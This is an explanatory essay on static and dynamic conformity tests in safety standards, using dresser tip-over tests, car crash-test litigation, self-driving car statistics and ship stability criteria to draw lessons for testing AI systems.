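# Static and dynamic conformity tests in safety standards, and what they mean for AI systems

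## What conformity tests are, and what makes one static or dynamic

A conformity test is a procedure for deciding whether a product meets a safety standard. Manufacturers, laboratories and regulators run these tests on furniture, cars, ships, medical devices and now artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a product often has to pass before it can go on sale. Engineers call a test static when it examines the product at rest, for instance under a set load, and dynamic when it examines the product's behaviour over time, while it moves or somebody interacts with it.

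A chest of drawers shows the difference. Under the 2019 edition of the main American standard for dressers, a tester stood the empty dresser on a hard, level floor, opened one drawer and gradually put a weight of about 50 pounds on it, to represent a five-year-old child. The dresser passed if it stayed upright. But a child climbing the same dresser pulls outward with the hands, pushes inward with the feet, and hangs some way in front of the drawers. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC's) *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022) explains that climbing children can exert a force greater than their own weight. A similar test in Australia and New Zealand uses 64 pounds, meant to represent a child just under six. CPSC estimates that this load is about equal to that of a 40-pound child, the weight of a typical four-year-old, climbing the open drawer.

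A hanging weight can stand in for a climbing child if it is heavy enough. Tests with hanging weights can't show how heavy that is, so CPSC paid researchers at the University of Michigan to watch 40 small children climb a frame fitted with force sensors.

### From hazard to certificate

The technical name for the whole procedure is conformity assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report by two European standards organisations, repeats the international definition of this as a "demonstration that specified requirements" hold for a product, process, system, person or body. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", so the assessment doesn't cover a hazard that nobody has turned into a written requirement, even if the hazard is well known.

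The hazard with dressers is that they can tip onto small children. In the STURDY Act of December 2022, the US Congress turned this hazard into a requirement that the safety standard protect children up to 72 months old from death or injury in a tip-over, with tests that simulate children of up to 60 pounds. ASTM International, a private standards organisation, supplied the test methods in its standard F2057-23, and the regulator, CPSC, made them binding in its *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023).

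Each method has a pass criterion. CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units*, a guidance page for businesses, describes three stability tests. In one, the tester puts a block under a dresser's rear legs to imitate carpet, hangs 60 pounds on the drawer or door most likely to make the dresser tip over, and waits 30 seconds to see whether it does. If the dresser passes all three tests and meets the other rules, such as those on warning labels, the maker or importer issues a certificate of compliance and can sell the dresser.

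Every step can leave out some of a product's operating conditions (the conditions, users and surroundings it meets in ordinary use). For example, ASTM (2023) excludes furniture that people have "blatantly misused", or have used carelessly or against the warnings. The committee therefore chooses which operating conditions count.

The certificate is narrower still. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, distinguishes verification, which confirms that a product fulfils its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it fulfils the requirements for a particular intended use. A conformity test provides verification. Whether a pass is also good evidence that the product is safe in use depends on the test's validity. One way to study validity is to measure the same quantity in the test and under operating conditions,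 then compare the results.

### Who writes the standard and who runs the test

*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour et al., 2023) explains that standards can be voluntary or binding, and that industry or government can lead their development. The dresser standard began as voluntary and later became binding. ASTM published the first edition in 2000, and CPSC staff took part in the committee's meetings from then on, but manufacturers did not have to follow the standard. When CPSC staff tested 61 dressers in 2016, 31 failed the stability requirements. The 2023 edition became law because Congress had instructed CPSC to adopt a voluntary standard if a suitable one appeared in time.

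In European product law, by contrast, legislators write broad "essential requirements" and leave the detail to standards organisations. For example, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) point out in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that the act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, but does not define "effectively". They contrast this with a European specification for medical tests that diagnose HIV or SARS-CoV-2. It sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, which metrics to record and the thresholds for acceptance, so a manufacturer knows what to do.

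A harmonised standard is a European standard that fills in such detail at the request of the European Commission, in support of an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take it to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but going without it can be expensive. According to CEN-CENELEC, makers of radio equipment may assess their own products if they use harmonised standards, but otherwise they must bring in a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government. Whoever drafts the test method therefore has considerable power, since a product that passes has for most practical purposes satisfied the law.

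Who runs the test is a separate matter from what the test contains. American makers of ordinary dressers certify their own products. A dresser designed mainly for children needs testing by an outside laboratory that CPSC has accepted, and it goes through the same stability tests. European law has a longer menu, in "modules" lettered A to H:

- In module A the maker does everything.
- In module B a notified body examines a specimen or a design, and a further module then covers whether the production run matches it.
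- In module G the notified body checks every single unit.
- In module H it assesses the maker's quality system.

Legislators choose among the modules largely by risk. For personal protective equipment, module A is enough for the lowest of three risk categories, and the two higher categories require a notified body.

Testing a specimen makes sense as long as the copies are alike. CPSC assumed each dresser model would sell about 10,000 units, all of them much like the one in the laboratory. An AI system may behave differently after an update, so Narayanan and colleagues recommended that US agencies set up processes to retest systems as they change.

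### Three questions inside the word "static"

A static test checks a product at rest, or an AI system on fixed inputs taken one at a time, against a set criterion. A dynamic test checks behaviour over time, with motion, interaction or feedback. These definitions fit simple cases, but many real tests are mixed because the word "static" combines three separate questions: whether the test covers behaviour over time, whether its inputs are fixed in advance, and whether its conditions match those of use.

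Behaviour over time and fixed inputs can combine in four ways:

| Behaviour over time? | Inputs fixed in advance? | Engineering example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A set weight on one open drawer | A published list of multiple-choice questions |
| No | No | An inspector chooses the drawer and the weight on the day | An examiner writes new questions, and the model answers each on its own |
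| Yes | Yes | A car on rollers follows a published schedule of speeds | A conversation in which every user message comes from a script |
| Yes | No | A car drives through ordinary traffic | A tester talks freely with the model and reacts to its answers |

The table has no column for how closely test conditions match those of use, because this is a matter of degree and varies within every row. A test can come closer to use without anything moving. In one of the current dresser tests, the tester opens all the drawers and, if they make up more than half of the storage space, fills them with simulated clothing at 8.5 pounds per cubic foot. CPSC staff had checked that figure by stuffing drawers with boys' clothes. They could exceed 10 pounds per cubic foot only by folding the clothes carefully, which they thought unlikely in a real household. The car on rollers has its wheels turning for most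 of the test, but the conditions are still very different from those on a road with rain, potholes and other drivers.

The same car shows that a test can be dynamic and also fully predictable. The schedule prescribes a speed for every second, and the manufacturer can read it long before the test. Engineers can then tune the car to exactly those accelerations, just as an AI developer could tune a model to a scripted conversation. More motion or more dialogue does not help against this kind of preparation. An element that the maker cannot know beforehand does help, but then two laboratories may no longer get the same result. Congress wanted realism and consistency together: the STURDY Act calls for tests that simulate real-world use and are also "objective, repeatable, reproducible, and measurable". (Repeatability is agreement between repeated results in one laboratory, and reproducibility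 is agreement between laboratories.)

Official labels are a poor guide to whether a test is static or dynamic. Congress also required the dresser tests to account for "dynamic force", and F2057-23 includes a test titled "Simulated Horizontal Dynamic Force". In engineering terms this test is static, because the tester builds up a 10-pound pull on a handhold over at least five seconds and holds it for at least ten, and nothing moves much unless the dresser is failing. The test may still be an acceptable stand-in for a tugging child. CPSC staff supported the 10-pound figure with a study in which children aged two to five pulled with between about 6 and 26 pounds of force, so the strongest pulled more than twice as hard as the tester does.

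Software testers use these terms differently, which can confuse readers who move between fields. They call testing static when they examine an item without running it. For AI systems, ISO/IEC give reviewing a dataset as an example of static testing, and running a data pipeline to observe the model's output as an example of dynamic testing. By that convention, a multiple-choice exam for a language model is dynamic because the model has to run to answer.

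AI researchers use "dynamic" differently. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Researchers call it dynamic when its maintainers regularly replace the questions, usually so that the new questions cannot have appeared in the models' training data. If each question is still a single item with a single answer, the benchmark does not test behaviour over time and belongs in the second row of the table.

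### Certifying a product or an organisation

All of the tests above examine a product, but many certificates are based on an audit of the organisation that makes it. A management-system standard such as ISO 9001, which covers quality management, sets requirements for a firm's procedures, including who is responsible for what, which records staff keep and how they deal with faults. An audit of a furniture company would check that the company has a procedure for stability testing and follows it, but the auditor need not test the furniture.

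Bodies that certify management systems follow one international standard (ISO/IEC 17021-1), while bodies that certify products, processes and services follow another (ISO/IEC 17065). CEN-CENELEC list both and identify the second as the preferred basis when third parties assess high-risk AI systems.

Medical software provides a serious argument for assessing the organisation. Under the EU's former medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to have their full quality system assessed, even where the law allowed them to rely on product examination and production checks. This was because a program can meet far more combinations of inputs than any laboratory could test, so checks on the finished product give too little assurance. The assessor instead looks at how the firm develops the software and monitors it after sale. The current regulations do not require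 a full quality system assessment, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices who has chosen product examination and production checks instead.

The argument works better for conventional software than for machine learning. Engineers can check each component of a conventional program against its intended behaviour and reason about the whole, so a disciplined process tells an assessor something about the product. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that most machine-learning systems can't be broken down this way. People have to learn how such a system behaves by testing it intensively, and even then the results are an uncertain guide to new situations. They say this is why many AI standards concentrate on governance processes, transparency and human control and stay vague on technical specifications. Auditors can check whether a developer followed the required procedures, but this reveals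 less about how a machine-learning system behaves than it would for conventional software.

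## Why standard writers prefer tests that can be repeated exactly

When a standard requires a test of the product itself, standard writers want the test to be repeatable, reproducible and valid. The first two are much easier to check than validity. A laboratory can test the same dresser ten times in an afternoon, then send it to another laboratory for ten more tests. Checking whether a pass means that the dresser is safe in use requires finding out what happens to dressers in people's homes, which can take years.

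Even a committee that cared only about validity would want some repeatability, because a test with poor repeatability can't be very valid. In the theory that psychologists use for exams, a test's correlation with whatever it is meant to predict cannot exceed the square root of its correlation with a repeat of itself. Suppose two laboratories give stability scores to the same dressers, their errors are independent, and their scores correlate at 0.64. Then neither laboratory's scores can correlate above 0.8 with safety in use. A perfectly repeatable test can still be misleading, though, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too light.

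### Defending a refusal in court

Another reason regulators care about repeatability is that manufacturers may sue them. A 1966 American law required car safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". In the early 1970s only about 20 to 30% of people wore their lap belts, so the federal road safety agency wrote a standard requiring protection that worked without the occupant doing anything, which in practice meant airbags. The test was a crash with a dummy in the seat. Chrysler, Ford and other carmakers sued, and in 1972 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the dummy was "not objective as required by the Act".

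The specification allowed the dummy's neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on its head. The requirements for the chest and the construction of the head were also too loose. Two laboratories could each build a dummy to the specification, crash identical cars and get different results. The court held that an objective test must be able to give identical results under identical conditions, and that the result must come from instruments rather than people's opinions. The agency had promised to disregard a failure in its own tests if differences between dummies explained it. The judges did not accept this, because officials would still have to judge whether the dummies had caused the failure.

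The carmakers had also argued that the dummy poorly predicted what happens to a human body. The court did not rule on this, since the loose specification was enough to decide the case. It deferred to the agency's expertise on whether airbags protected people better than belts. An agency lawyer could reasonably conclude that judges will examine a test's repeatability closely and leave much of the question of its validity to the experts.

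The court also told the agency to delay the airbag requirement until it had specified a better dummy. One judge dissented in part. He thought Congress had applied the word "objective" to the safety standard, not the test instrument, and warned that the decision would indefinitely postpone a device that promised to save lives.

A crash test is about as dynamic as a test can be, and the court had no objection to that. The agency itself had pointed out that it could fix the dummy's design with detailed blueprints. So a dynamic test can be repeatable, but somebody has to pay for the work that makes it so. (The STURDY Act's demand for objective dresser tests came half a century later.)

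### Cost, equal treatment and committees

Static tests are usually cheap and quick. A tester can check a dresser with some weights, a level floor and a stopwatch, and a small firm can do this in its own workshop. Static tests are also easy to enforce. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, ask why US agencies often prescribe how firms must build something, although presidents since 1993 have told agencies to set a required result instead. One possible explanation they offer, but don't test, is that prescriptive rules are easier to analyse, monitor and enforce. This would apply equally well to simple tests.

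Makers also want to know that their competitors face the same test. If the result depends on the laboratory, a firm can lose sales to a rival whose product is no safer. The usual remedy is to write the procedure in more detail, which can become expensive. Montgomery and colleagues quote the legal scholar Cary Coglianese on the American rules for nitrogen oxide emissions from engines. The Environmental Protection Agency let manufacturers choose how to reduce these emissions, but over several decades it added more and more instructions for measuring them. Manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to understand and follow the instructions.

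Standards committees also tend to favor repeatable tests because they work by consensus. A draft generally has to get past sustained objections from manufacturers, laboratories, regulators and consumer groups. If members disagree about whether a test is reproducible, they can send the same samples to several laboratories and compare the results. They have no equally simple way to settle how roughly a typical child treats a dresser, or how much rough treatment the manufacturer should have to allow for, which is partly a question of who is responsible for an accident. A member who expects to lose from a realistic test can therefore keep the argument going for a long time, and firms whose products pass the existing test have little reason to want a new one.

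### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that makers submit 1,000 designs and that 100 of these are dangerous in use. A committee can choose between a static and a dynamic test, with these results:

| | Static test | Dynamic test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous designs that the test catches | 60 | 90 |
| Dangerous designs that reach the market | 40 | 10 |
| Designs on which two laboratories disagree | 10 | 100 |

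If each design sells 10,000 units, as CPSC assumed for dressers, the static test lets 400,000 dangerous units into people's homes and the dynamic test lets in 100,000. The dynamic test keeps 30 more dangerous designs off the market but produces 90 more disputes, or three for each of those designs. So, leaving aside the price of the tests, the dynamic test is better if one dangerous design does more harm than three disputes. If a dispute costs $50,000 in repeat tests, legal fees and lost sales, the break-even point is $150,000 of harm per dangerous design, which is only $15 per unit sold. One serious injury to a child could easily cost more than $150,000.

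A committee might still choose the static test because dangerous designs and disputed results affect different people. Nobody knows in advance which families the 40 dangerous designs will harm, and hardly any of those families will have heard of the committee. A dispute affects a particular manufacturer, who probably has a lawyer, and a regulator, who must explain why it refused a design that another laboratory had passed.

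Reproducibility also matters for safety. Suppose a maker whose design fails at one laboratory can take it to the other and use whichever certificate it gets. If 40 of the 90 dangerous designs caught by the dynamic test are among the disputed ones, those 40 now get through and the test stops only 50. The static test would also stop 50, even if all ten of its disputed designs were dangerous ones that it had caught, so the dynamic test would lose its whole advantage. A regulator could prevent this by making firms report every result or by letting one laboratory make the final decision.

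The example leaves out safe designs that fail. A test that caught 90 dangerous designs but also rejected 300 safe ones would be much less attractive, and its makers would have to collect evidence on wrongly rejected designs before anyone could say which test was better.

### When designers aim at the test

Manufacturers read the standard and change their products, although so far the designs have been held fixed whichever test the committee chose. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is a later paraphrase. Around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued similarly that the more people use a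 quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor.

Goodhart's law matters for safety tests because many of them rely on a correlation. Before anyone designs for the test, dressers that stay upright with 50 pounds on an open drawer tend to be heavy and deep, so they also tend to stay upright when a child climbs them. Once dressers must pass the test to be sold, makers have a reason to look for the cheapest change that lets an empty dresser pass on a hard floor. That change might not help much when the dresser is on carpet with several full drawers open.

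In the invented example, suppose makers modify all 60 designs that failed the static test until they pass. The changes remove the danger in 40 designs and only improve the test result in the other 20. Failures fall from 60 to zero, but dangerous designs fall only from 100 to 60, because those 20 remain, along with the 40 that the test never caught. All 60 dangerous designs now have certificates, so a regulator who looked only at test results would think the problem was solved.

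Campbell's law also suggests that engineers may spend time on passing the test instead of looking for other ways the product might hurt somebody. This can happen without dishonesty, although some makers of diesel cars installed software that recognised the laboratory test. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a workshop of regulators and researchers at which one participant warned that a firm free to choose how it meets a target may choose a method that unintentionally creates a new risk elsewhere.

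Designers can prepare for any fully predictable test, but the harm this does depends on what the test measures. If a maker adds enough weight to the back of a dresser just to pass a harder test, the dresser is still harder to tip over. Designing to the test does the most harm when a product can pass without any change to what causes injuries.

### Rare harms and realistic tests

For rare harms, standards often shouldn't use the most realistic test available, because a realistic trial will usually end without harm, and that outcome is only weak evidence of safety.

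Suppose a product causes harm with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs enough harmless uses to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *n* trials without harm show that the rate of harm is probably below about 3/*n*. If researchers watched 300 dressers in ordinary homes for a year and none tipped over, they could conclude only that fewer than about one in 100 tips over each year, and furniture that tipped over that often would be very unsafe.

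*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. It gives the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States as 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. The 3/*n* rule gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

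The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the same formula, extended to allow for it, requires about 435 million miles. The test would also reject many good cars. A car twice as safe as human drivers would still average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only about a 22% chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that it would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet, to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

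Real fleets have since grown much larger than 100 cars. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and, by its own figures, 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly RAND's number, but the company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the areas where it drives. Waymo has more data on injuries, which are more common, and reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The mileage total also combines many versions of the software, while the 3/*n* rule applies only if the risk stays the same. And Waymo collected these miles largely by carrying passengers, so a regulator could not have had this evidence before deciding whether to let the service start.

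An artificial test can avoid the long wait by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. The hanging-weight test for dressers, for example, gives its result in 30 seconds. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock note that engineers can define the conditions in which curtain airbags will operate and recreate them in a laboratory, where they measure properties such as inflation time at different temperatures and then crash a car. Traffic is too varied for this, so for self-driving cars Kalra and Paddock recommend adding simulations, tests of selected scenarios and pilot studies to ordinary road driving, along with regulations that can change as evidence comes in. They expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

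All such shortcuts depend on someone choosing the right dangerous situation to test, and repeating the test will not reveal a hazard that the committee left out.

### Rules for hazards that are hard to measure

A standard that sets a requirement and a pass criterion also needs a test. If nobody can devise a good one, regulators can use other kinds of rule. Three kinds of rule for dressers might look like this:

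- A performance rule sets the result. The dresser must stay upright with 60 pounds on an open drawer, and the maker decides how to achieve this.
- A design rule prescribes the construction. Every dresser must have a lock that lets only one drawer open at a time.
- A management-based rule prescribes what the firm does. The maker must study how its furniture could tip over, write a plan to prevent this, and follow up complaints.

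Performance rules work best when the regulator can measure the result directly, for example with a monitor in a factory chimney. According to Coglianese and Nash, they are harder to apply to rare disasters such as a nuclear accident, because the regulator has to rely on a model's predictions. One participant in their workshop worried that this invites "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret models and data so that their plans look safe.

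With a design rule, an inspector only needs to check that the lock is there. Coglianese and Nash suggest that design rules may be preferable when the risk is high and existing technology works well. Small firms may also prefer them, since working out their own solution costs money. But a design rule can keep old technology in use, and several participants called such rules a "fig leaf" because nobody may know how much safety the prescribed design provides.

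For a hazard that is hard to measure, the best choice depends mainly on whether a proven remedy exists. If one does, regulators can require it without measuring the hazard in every product. If not, a management-based rule is probably the best of the three, because the firm usually knows more about its product than the regulator does and can change its methods as it learns. Waymo's "safety case" is an example of what such a rule could require. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. Waymo uses it in deciding whether the system is ready for the road, then compares the system's crash record with what the argument led the company to expect.

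The danger of self-delusion is at least as great here, because the firm produces both the argument and most of the evidence. A management-based rule therefore needs outside reviewers and warning signs that appear before a disaster. Coglianese and Nash cite unusually frequent shutdowns at a nuclear plant, which suggest that something is wrong even though they are not dangerous in themselves.

Regulators can also combine the approaches. The US Federal Railroad Administration requires passenger trains to have sections that absorb crash energy, which is a design rule, and it also sets how much energy they must absorb in crash tests. It is hard to compare how well these rules work. Coglianese and Nash searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with the alternatives and found none, so their advice is based on the reasoning and experience of the people at the workshop.

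## Two case histories: ship stability and furniture tip-over

A ship and a chest of drawers both tip over when something turns them harder than their own weight turns them back. For decades the main standards for both checked this at rest. Naval architects calculated a ship's stability in still water, and testers hung a weight on a dresser on a hard floor. Experts knew that these checks left out some dangerous situations, but it took a long time for any rule to cover them.

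### The righting lever

When a ship heels (leans to one side), its weight still acts straight down through its centre of gravity. The water pushes up through the centre of the underwater part of the hull, which moves towards the lower side, where more of the hull is now submerged. The two forces are out of line and turn the ship back upright. The horizontal distance between them is the righting lever, or GZ.

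If an engineer works out GZ for each angle of heel and plots the results, the graph is the righting-lever curve. It normally climbs from zero to a peak, then falls back to zero at the angle beyond which the ship capsizes. Three things about the curve matter most:

- Its steepness at the start gives the metacentric height, or GM. At small angles GZ is about GM × sin(heel angle), so a ship with a large GM resists the first few degrees of heel strongly.
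- Its peak shows the largest steady heeling force that the ship can withstand.
- The area under it up to some angle, multiplied by the ship's weight, is the energy that wind and waves need to supply to heel the ship that far.

Physics doesn't determine how large these should be, and for a long time people set minimum values after disasters. Kobyliński's *Stability Criteria* recounts that the British Admiralty adopted early criteria after the loss of the warship *Captain*, and that a German mariners' association recommended a minimum curve after 15 fishing boats sank in the North Sea in one night in December 1894. In 1939 the Finnish engineer Jaakko Rahola proposed limits more systematically, by comparing the stability of ships that had capsized with that of ships that had operated safely. Several countries used his criteria unofficially.

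In 1968 the United Nations agency for shipping, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), recommended the first international criteria. Delegations from Poland and West Germany had developed them, again from statistics on ships. The 2008 Intact Stability Code, which covers ships with undamaged hulls, has nearly the same criteria:

| Property of the righting-lever curve | Minimum |
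|---|---|
| Area up to 30° of heel | 0.055 metre-radians |
| Area up to 40°, or up to the angle at which water enters the hull if that is smaller | 0.090 metre-radians |
| Area between those two angles | 0.030 metre-radians |
| GZ at some angle of 30° or more | 0.20 m |
| Angle at which GZ peaks | 25° |
| GM | 0.15 m |

IMO added a "weather criterion" in 1985, which covers a ship without power in severe wind and waves. All of these criteria were recommendations until the 2008 Code made the main ones compulsory, 40 years after IMO adopted the first of them.

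The criteria seem to have worked fairly well. Critics complained from the start that the criteria relied on loose assumptions, but Kobyliński (2018), in *New Generation Stability Norms*, says they suited the great majority of ships and that stability accidents became much rarer. Rahola's method is also attractive because it starts from real accidents. But it can separate safe ships from unsafe ones only if new ships resemble those in the sample, and the 1968 recommendation for cargo and passenger ships covered only those under 100 metres long.

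### Parametric rolling

The righting-lever curve is calculated for flat water. In waves about as long as the ship, GM rises and falls as each wave passes, because the width of the hull at the waterline changes. This matters most for container ships, whose bow and stern are narrow near the bottom but widen higher up to make room for containers on deck. When a wave crest is amidships, the bow and stern are in troughs, with the waterline at their narrow lower parts, and GM falls. When a trough is amidships, the wide upper parts of the bow and stern dip into the water and GM rises.

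Parametric rolling happens when these changes fall into step with the ship's own roll:

1. A small disturbance heels the ship a few degrees to one side. A trough is amidships, so GM is high and the ship swings back hard.
2. The ship passes through upright just as a crest arrives amidships. GM is now low, so little slows the roll, and the ship heels further to the other side than it did before.
3. Another trough arrives as the ship reaches the end of this swing. GM is high again and throws the ship back even harder.
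4. The same thing happens on the way back, and each roll is larger than the last.

The danger is greatest when the ship meets waves at intervals of half its roll period, so that GM goes through two full cycles during each complete roll. A child on a swing builds up motion in a similar way by standing up and crouching twice in each full swing. The roll can build even when the waves come from straight ahead and nothing pushes the ship sideways.

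The roll period comes from a standard formula:

*T* = 2π*k* / √(*g* × GM)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *k* describes how far the ship's mass lies from its roll axis, typically about 0.4 times the ship's width. For a ship 40 metres wide with a GM of 2 metres, *k* is 16 metres and *T* is about 23 seconds. The ship will therefore resonate if it meets a wave about every 11 seconds.

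This ship has more than 13 times the minimum GM of 0.15 metres. If its GZ followed the small-angle formula up to 30 degrees, its GZ there would be 1 metre, five times the minimum, and the area under the curve would be nearly five times the required area. So it would easily pass these static criteria.

How fast the rolling grows depends on how much GM varies and how quickly the water damps the motion. Suppose GM swings between 1 and 3 metres, which is 50% either side of its average, and that in calm water each roll is 27% smaller than the one before (a damping ratio of 5%). In the simplest model, rolls grow at exact resonance if the fractional variation in GM is more than four times the damping ratio. Here the variation is 0.5 and four times the damping ratio is 0.2, so the rolls grow. Each is about 1.6 times as large as the last, and a 2-degree roll grows to 30 degrees after about six rolls,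 or a little over two minutes. The model becomes unreliable at large angles, where damping usually increases and the average GM changes, so some ships would settle into rolling that is uncomfortable but not dangerous.

Speed matters too, because the faster a ship heads into waves, the more often it meets them. Suppose the same ship is 260 metres long and heads into waves of its own length, which travel at about 20 metres per second in deep water. At 20 knots it meets a wave every 8.5 seconds, which is too often for resonance. If the captain slows to about 5 knots to protect the ship from the storm, it meets one every 11 seconds.

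Raising GM to 3 metres would increase static stability and shorten the roll period to about 18.5 seconds, which would change the dangerous speed to about 15 knots. The same one-metre variation would be a smaller fraction of the average GM, so the rolling would grow more slowly, by a factor of about 1.2 per roll. The ship would be somewhat safer, but a committee couldn't deal with this hazard just by raising the minimum GM.

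### From the APL China to the 2020 guidelines

The Victorian engineer William Froude had already noticed that ships could roll badly when their roll period was twice their pitching period, and researchers had worked out much of the theory of this parametric rolling by the 1950s. According to Kobyliński, the Polish delegation asked IMO to consider parametric rolling and several other dangerous situations in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The responsible sub-committee discussed the proposals briefly and decided that it could not work out usable recommendations. IMO instead added a warning to its rules. In the current Code, it warns captains that compliance "does not ensure immunity against capsizing, regardless of circumstances", and asks them to use good seamanship.

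In October 1998 the *APL China*, a container ship about 40 metres wide and 260 metres long, met a violent storm on its way from Taiwan to Seattle. The captain slowed down and tried to steer into the waves. In a 2003 engineering study of the accident, France, Levadou and colleagues wrote that the ship rolled as far as 35 to 40 degrees to each side. Of almost 1,300 containers on deck, about a third went overboard and the storm damaged another third. Their model tests and simulations pointed to parametric rolling. Slowing down and heading into a storm is generally good seamanship, so the Code's warning would have been of little use to a captain who did not know about parametric rolling.

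Kobyliński calls a container-ship accident of this kind the main reason why IMO took up parametric rolling. Work on "second generation" criteria began in 2008, and the sub-committee expected to need three or four years. Six years later it had not finished even the simplest level. IMO finally issued interim guidelines in 2020, about 40 years after the Polish proposals. They cover five ways in which stability can fail:

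- Parametric rolling.
- Pure loss of stability, when a wave crest stays amidships long enough for a ship with low GM to heel dangerously or capsize.
- Surf-riding and broaching, when a wave from behind carries the ship along and turns it sideways.
- Dead ship condition, when a ship without power lies exposed to wind and waves.
- Excessive acceleration, when the ship rolls back so violently that it injures people or damages cargo.

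The last of these can result from too much GM, so a rule that only sets a minimum could never catch it.

Each failure has three levels of assessment. Level 1 is a simple calculation from the ship's shape and speed, and it is meant to be cautious. If a ship does not pass level 1, the designer can try level 2, which uses simplified physics and is less strict. Level 3, direct stability assessment, simulates the ship's motion in waves. A ship that remains vulnerable can still operate with restrictions or guidance, for instance on which speeds and headings to avoid in certain seas. This approach is sensible because most ships should need only the level 1 calculation.

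When several countries tried the early drafts on sample ships, about 40 out of 57 failed levels 1 and 2. Norway objected that neither operating experience nor accident statistics suggested that so many ships were dangerous. Some ships also passed level 1 and then failed level 2, which should not happen if level 1 is the stricter test. Kobyliński thinks this was predictable, because the two levels used different methods instead of rougher and finer versions of the same one.

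Norway's objection is reasonable, but the 40 failures don't prove that the criteria were wrong. A vulnerable ship can avoid accidents for years because its crew handles it well or because it never meets a dangerous combination of waves and speed. As with self-driving cars, an accident-free record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The trial did show that these drafts could not work as a filter, because most designers would have had to move on to simulations that were not ready.

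The guidelines still appear to be voluntary in 2026. IMO issued them as a circular for trial use and asked governments to report their experience. The compulsory criteria remained those of the 2008 Code. A government can apply the guidelines to ships under its flag, but a new container ship can meet the international minimum without any check for parametric rolling.

Kobyliński does not think the new criteria are the best way to make ships safer. In his view, human error plays a part in 80 to 90% of accidents, and a captain can usually stop parametric rolling with a small change of speed or course. He also cites an analysis of about 300 accident reports that found no case due to parametric resonance alone. He would prefer IMO to start with a risk analysis, multiplying the probability of each failure by its consequences, and then adopt whatever measures reduce the risk most, including training.

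He is probably right that a design rule alone won't prevent most accidents. But he also says that accidents with a single cause are extremely rare, so if a criterion were justified only by accidents "due to parametric resonance alone", hardly any hazard would deserve one. A captain can change course in time only if he recognises what is happening, perhaps at night and within a few minutes. A designer who calculates the dangerous combinations of speed and waves can tell the captain about them in advance, so operating guidance depends on the same technical work as a design rule.

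### What the old dresser test left out

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counted 234 deaths in the United States between January 2000 and April 2022 from dressers and other clothing storage units tipping over. The victims were 199 children and 35 adults, and most of the adults were 65 or older. A television also fell in 104 of the children's deaths. In the other 95, nearly all of the children were three or younger. CPSC also estimates that hospital emergency departments treated about 60,100 children for tip-over injuries from 2006 to 2021.

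The reports on those 95 deaths often leave things out, but the details they do give are quite consistent:

| What the report recorded | Reports with this detail | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| What the child was doing | 49 | Climbing (37) |
| What was in the drawers | 56 | Drawers partly or completely full (53) |
| The floor | 58 | Carpet or rug (47) |

The 2019 edition of the American standard included none of these conditions. Its only tests were the one with 50 pounds on one open drawer and another with every drawer of the empty dresser open and no added weight.

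The committee can't have overlooked the hazard completely, because the same standard required a label warning parents not to let children stand, climb or hang on the dresser, and not to open more than one drawer at a time. But the standard did not include a test for a climbing child and several open drawers together. CPSC thought the advice about drawers was unrealistic, and it found reports of children as young as 13 months opening every drawer.

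The old test was still better than nothing. In 156 non-fatal incidents, CPSC staff could establish whether the dresser met the 2019 stability requirements, and 106 of the dressers did not. When staff tested 188 dressers in 2018 and 2019, mostly popular models from large shops, 91% passed. If that sample is typical, dressers that failed the test were much more common in accidents than in shops. The comparison is rough, because many of the dressers in accidents were older and half of an earlier sample had failed. But 50 of the dressers that tipped over in the non-fatal incidents had passed, as had at least two that killed children.

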